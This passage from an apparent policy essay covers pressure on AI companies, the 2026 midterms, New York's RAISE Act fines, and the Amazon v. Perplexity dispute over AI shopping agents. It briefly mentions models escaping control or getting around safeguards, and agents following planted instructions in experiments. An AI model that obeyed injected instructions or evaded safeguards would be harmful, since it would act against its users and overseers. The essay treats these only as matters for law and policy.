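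Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that, after Coxon's resignation, the company had claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Anthropic announced no change in its research in response to the critics.

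This case doesn't fit the rule that companies make concessions when they need money. Anthropic wanted a huge sum from investors, but the critics couldn't control what investors did. The critics also told investors little new, because Anthropic had already warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. Large investors had hardly any time to reconsider, since Anthropic was due to set its share price on the day the statement came out.

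The demand was also far more expensive than the one OpenAI had met. The Center complained that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. If investors were buying shares partly for that reason, abandoning the research could have cost Anthropic more than ignoring the critics. Investors have leverage over a company that needs their money, and they may want what others are protesting against.

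Anthropic had responded better to a smaller complaint in June, when researchers objected that its Fable 5 model applied some safeguards without telling users. The company apologised and admitted it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). It had filed confidentially for its IPO that month, so it had reason to avoid a scandal, and telling people when a safeguard is on is a much smaller concession than giving up a line of research.

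The statement's backers may still be able to hurt Anthropic's hiring. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many researchers in that community now distrust the company. If enough of them refused to work there, Anthropic could lose people who are hard to replace. But it has grown to more than 5,000 employees, so it may need the community less than it once did.

### Did AI move votes?

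Two weeks before the listing, the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. They also won the governorships of Texas, Georgia, New Mexico and Nevada, which all have important data-centre markets, as Eastmoney noted. The party has no comprehensive plan for AI, but many of its politicians oppose speeding up development.

AI was a prominent issue in the campaign. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. One edition of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* was headlined "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation".

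Most candidates who support AI regulation can win even if the issue changes nobody's vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 candidates support regulation, 80 of them Democrats and 20 Republicans, and that no voter is thinking about AI. In a good year for Democrats, 65% of these Democrats and 45% of these Republicans win, which makes 61 winners. To find the effect of a candidate's position on AI, researchers would have to compare candidates of the same party, in similar districts, who took different positions.

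*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the news site Transformer, concludes that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This more cautious reading is probably the better one, given the size of the Democratic victory. The local exceptions make sense, because people voting on a nearby data centre are deciding an AI issue directly, while AI is only one of many issues in a vote for Congress.

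Voters may have gained some leverage even if few of them chose a candidate because of AI. According to Transformer, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour safety rules did well. A politician who supports regulation has less to fear from the industry if its spending on advertisements against her doesn't work. Politicians may also act on the belief that AI changed how people voted, which could affect the law even if the belief is wrong.

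Anthropic took this risk seriously enough to warn investors in its IPO filing that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

The election had changed no federal AI law by early December, and the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. Transformer considers strong AI laws much more likely than before, but points out that a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

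But the election could soon give some existing requests more force. On the day of Warren's letter, three House Democrats separately asked Anthropic and four other companies to list cases in which models had escaped control or got around safeguards. They also asked the companies to report any new case within 48 hours, or 24 if it involved critical infrastructure. Yang notes that the request created no new legal duty. The three belonged to the minority party, so the companies could ignore them at little risk. From January their party will run the House committees, which can issue subpoenas, and a company that defies a subpoena can end up in court.

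### From a vote to a fine

A law can keep pressure on a company after protests end and voters lose interest. But voters must first elect legislators who care about the problem. The legislators must then define a duty clearly enough for a court to tell whether a company has broken it, and give an official the power to sue. If the official wins, the court orders the company to pay. If any of these steps is likely to fail, P is small.

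New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows this design. It will apply to developers of advanced AI with annual revenue above 500 million dollars (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks these rules, and the fine for a first violation is up to 1 million dollars. The legislature passed the bill in 2025, so the Act isn't a result of the midterms.

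A fixed deadline is much easier to enforce than Altman's "plenty of notice". Everyone can agree on whether 72 hours have passed, although a company might still dispute whether an incident was critical or when it learned of the incident. The duty to report also gives officials information they would otherwise lack, which they could use to investigate further or write stricter rules. It may help customers less, since the company reports to the state and customers may never hear of the incident.

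The fine itself is small. For the smallest company covered, 1 million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue, or less than 18 hours of revenue. If a company could save 20 million dollars by hiding an incident until after a share sale, P would be only 0.05, even if the company were certain to get caught.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. The technology industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to lower the limits to 1 million and 3 million. Companies can use voice too, and their lobbying seems to have helped lower the fines. Under the original limits, P in this example could have reached 0.5 for a first violation and 1.5 for a later one, so a repeat offender would have lost money by hiding the incident.

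A company may still obey for other reasons. Hiding an incident could lead shareholders to sue or make a government less willing to sign a contract, and either could cost far more than the fine. Legislators can also raise the limits, and Congress can override a state's rules with stricter or weaker ones.

New York can collect its fines today because AI companies have customers, offices and bank accounts within reach of American courts. The state might have much less power over a provider that is run by AI systems and could move its work elsewhere.

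The Act also wouldn't help Ana, because it covers dangerous failures of advanced models, not unpaid money. Suppose her legislators passed a similar law for providers that break payment agreements, with the same limit on fines. If her provider had cut 10,000 monthly payments by $300 each, it would save $36 million a year. It could pay a $1 million fine for the whole scheme and keep the remaining $35 million.

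## A court case: may a person's AI agent enter?

Ana would need regulators less if an advocate AI could act for her inside her account. But the advocate would have to be able to enter a website to compare prices, cancel a subscription or file a complaint there. Amazon spent much of 2026 in court trying to keep one such agent out of its store. The law firm WSGR says the case produced the first federal appeals ruling on how the main US anti-hacking law applies to AI agents. The case is between two of today's companies, both of which answer to American courts.

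In the earlier example of an unlawful 2-dollar monthly charge, the provider backed down because agents had made it easy for customers to complain and leave. If it can block those agents, it can keep the charge, however much it values its customers.

### Amazon against Comet

Perplexity, a start-up best known for its AI search engine, makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find headphones on Amazon and buy the best pair, and it clicks through the site in her account.

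Around late 2024, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using its shopping agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet. Amazon tried to block the Assistant with software and sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop, but neither worked. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon sued on 4 November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on someone's behalf.

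Part of the dispute was about the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use it to signal that an agent was active. Amazon said such a signal would allow it to block the Assistant, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). So an agent can avoid looking like an intruder by identifying itself, but it may then be blocked. Making agents identify themselves would help customers only if companies then had to admit them, which Senator Warner's bill would require of large online services.

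Amazon argued in its complaint that trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick" is just as unlawful, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reported that Amazon also alleged that Comet sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers.

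The comparison with delivery apps isn't very convincing, because the Assistant was closer to a friend whom a customer sends to the shop with her card. But the security worry is reasonable. An agent that followed planted instructions, as some did in Liu's experiments, could do a lot of damage while logged in to someone's account.

Amazon also had commercial reasons to keep agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). An agent that ignored sponsored results would still bring Amazon a sale but make its ads less valuable. Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature that buys goods from other companies' websites, as PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reported. Customers could use Amazon's tools instead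 of Comet, but those tools would have a conflict of interest.

### The user or the agent's maker?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. Under the part Amazon relied on, a company can sue anyone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation, obtains information and causes a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. Customers had Amazon's permission to use their own accounts, but Perplexity had no permission. The result therefore depended on whether the customer or Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers when the Assistant was used to shop.

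On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in northern California, sided with Amazon, though she thought the question was close. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before the court decides the whole case. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if it had the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The injunction was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

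At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. Another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. A news report on Stockopedia quotes both.

On 4 August the court lifted the injunction, largely because of how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and exchanges data with Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's computers.

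The judges held that the user entered with the Assistant's help, rather than Perplexity entering through the Assistant. The Assistant couldn't be the intruder either, because the Act punishes "whoever" gains access, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them describing the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". California's computer-crime law defines access more broadly, but Amazon's claim under it failed for the same reason.

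The judges also worried about making shoppers criminals. If Perplexity had violated the Act, its users might be guilty of helping it. The Act applies in prosecutions as well as lawsuits, and courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused.

Amazon also failed to persuade the judges that it was likely to suffer serious harm. The judges thought customers would blame the Assistant for a poor shopping experience because they had chosen to use it, and found the evidence of a security risk limited. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

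PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn’t a Hacker* (2026) compares the Assistant to a GPS that directs a driver to a shop but leaves her to walk through the door. This comparison makes the case look easier than it was, because the Assistant also enters the shopping site and adds items to the basket. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were hardly passive when they directed those steps. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) reports that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

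A court could reasonably have decided that the user and Perplexity were both accessing the site. But an anti-hacking law seems a poor way to settle the dispute, since a win for Amazon might have let website owners make a customer's choice of helper a crime.

### What the ruling leaves open

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused Amazon's request on 10 September.

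The court decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws. It did not give people the "right to hire labor" that Perplexity had talked of in a post quoted by Customer Experience Dive. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort, the law of civil wrongs. Amazon could still win the case, and appeals courts in other parts of the country could reach a different conclusion.

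The ruling may not protect an agent that visits websites from its maker's own computers. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures, which collected people's social media in one place, liable in a dispute with Facebook. The judges in Amazon's case distinguished that decision, partly because it was mostly about authorisation, but didn't overturn it. WSGR therefore advises companies that operate agents to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the websites their agents visit.

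The advocates that Kapoor and colleagues describe could follow that advice by running on people's own machines. They wouldn't necessarily need a weak model that fits on a home computer. Comet, for example, runs on the user's machine but gets its instructions from Perplexity's servers.

A more independent agent might also lose the protection. The judges noted that the Assistant needs directions from its user, whereas Krier's advocates would form a coalition as soon as a factory proposed to pollute more, apparently without waiting for each resident to ask. The more an advocate does by itself, the harder it is to argue that its user is entering the site, so sites may find it easier to legally exclude the most useful advocates.

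In September Amazon turned from hacking law to contract law. On the 20th it began blocking Muse, a new AI agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the terms they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint the next day, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement was about which computers contact Amazon's, the accusation threatens the main finding behind the August ruling. No court appears to have decided the matter by early December.

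Muse may also be easier to challenge under hacking law. TechSpot reports that Muse runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, so Meta's servers may connect directly to Amazon's.

### What a company can still do

The court didn't order Amazon to let anybody's agent in. A company that wants to keep advocates out still has several options.

- It can forbid agents in its terms of service and act against customers who break those terms. A footnote in the opinion confirms that Amazon can still regulate access this way.
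- It can require visitors to log in, use software that detects bots, and limit how many requests a visitor makes. The law firm Ropes & Gray recommends all of these, according to PYMNTS.
- It can design its service so that agents struggle to use it, for instance by accepting cancellations only by phone, which defeated most of the assistants in Huang and Xiao's simulation.
- It can admit only agents whose makers accept its conditions. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with possible partners.
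- It can sue an agent's maker on other grounds, such as interfering with its business relationships or getting around technical protections.

Enforcing the terms of service could hurt customers more than it hurts the agent's maker. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Amazon might not want to sue its customers, but it could threaten to close their accounts. Someone who loses an Amazon account can shop elsewhere, but if Ana's provider closed her account because her advocate had logged in, she would lose her medical advice and her only way to send forms to the town office. If the provider threatened to do that, she would probably give up the advocate.

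A company can use technical barriers to block agents without winning a lawsuit. Amazon's barriers failed against Comet but stopped at least some people from using Muse. Agents will probably get better at passing for people while companies get better at detecting them. This could hurt even customers who don't use agents, because a test hard enough to stop a capable AI will also stop some people.

A deal between the companies could also leave customers worse off. Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over what customers' agents may do, but the customers aren't parties to the case. The companies could agree to let the Assistant in if it stopped comparing Amazon's prices with other shops' prices. An agent that needs a company's permission to enter has a reason to avoid annoying that company, which seriously weakens it as an advocate for the customer.

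Companies have some reason to admit agents. Perplexity argued that easier shopping would bring Amazon more sales, and customers who like their agents may prefer shops that accept them. But cancellations and complaints usually cost a company money, so it might let agents buy things but block them from cancelling or complaining.

Goldman points out that website owners need some power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, but will claim more than they need. One compromise would let companies make agents identify themselves and limit how often agents visit, but require companies to accept a cancellation or complaint from any agent a customer had authorised. This would protect an advocate's most important work without making every website admit every bot.

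### A court that both sides obey

Perplexity defied Amazon's demands but not the judge's order. When the injunction was about to take effect, Perplexity asked a higher court to suspend it. After losing the appeal, Amazon asked for a rehearing and then amended its complaint. Both companies do business in the United States and would risk heavy penalties by disobeying its courts. But the August ruling barely tested Amazon's obedience, because it didn't require Amazon to do anything.

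An order to admit agents would be harder to enforce than a ban. A court can check fairly easily whether Comet has stopped buying things on Amazon. But a company that had to admit Comet could slow its pages, keep changing their layout or reject logins as suspicious, and somebody would have to prove it did this to keep agents out.

In an AI-run economy, Ana's provider might control both the computers her advocate needs to enter and the software that decides who gets in. Georgia kept taking Cherokee land after losing in the Supreme Court because nobody with enough power stopped it. A provider that officials couldn't force to obey could likewise lose a case about access and still keep her advocate out.
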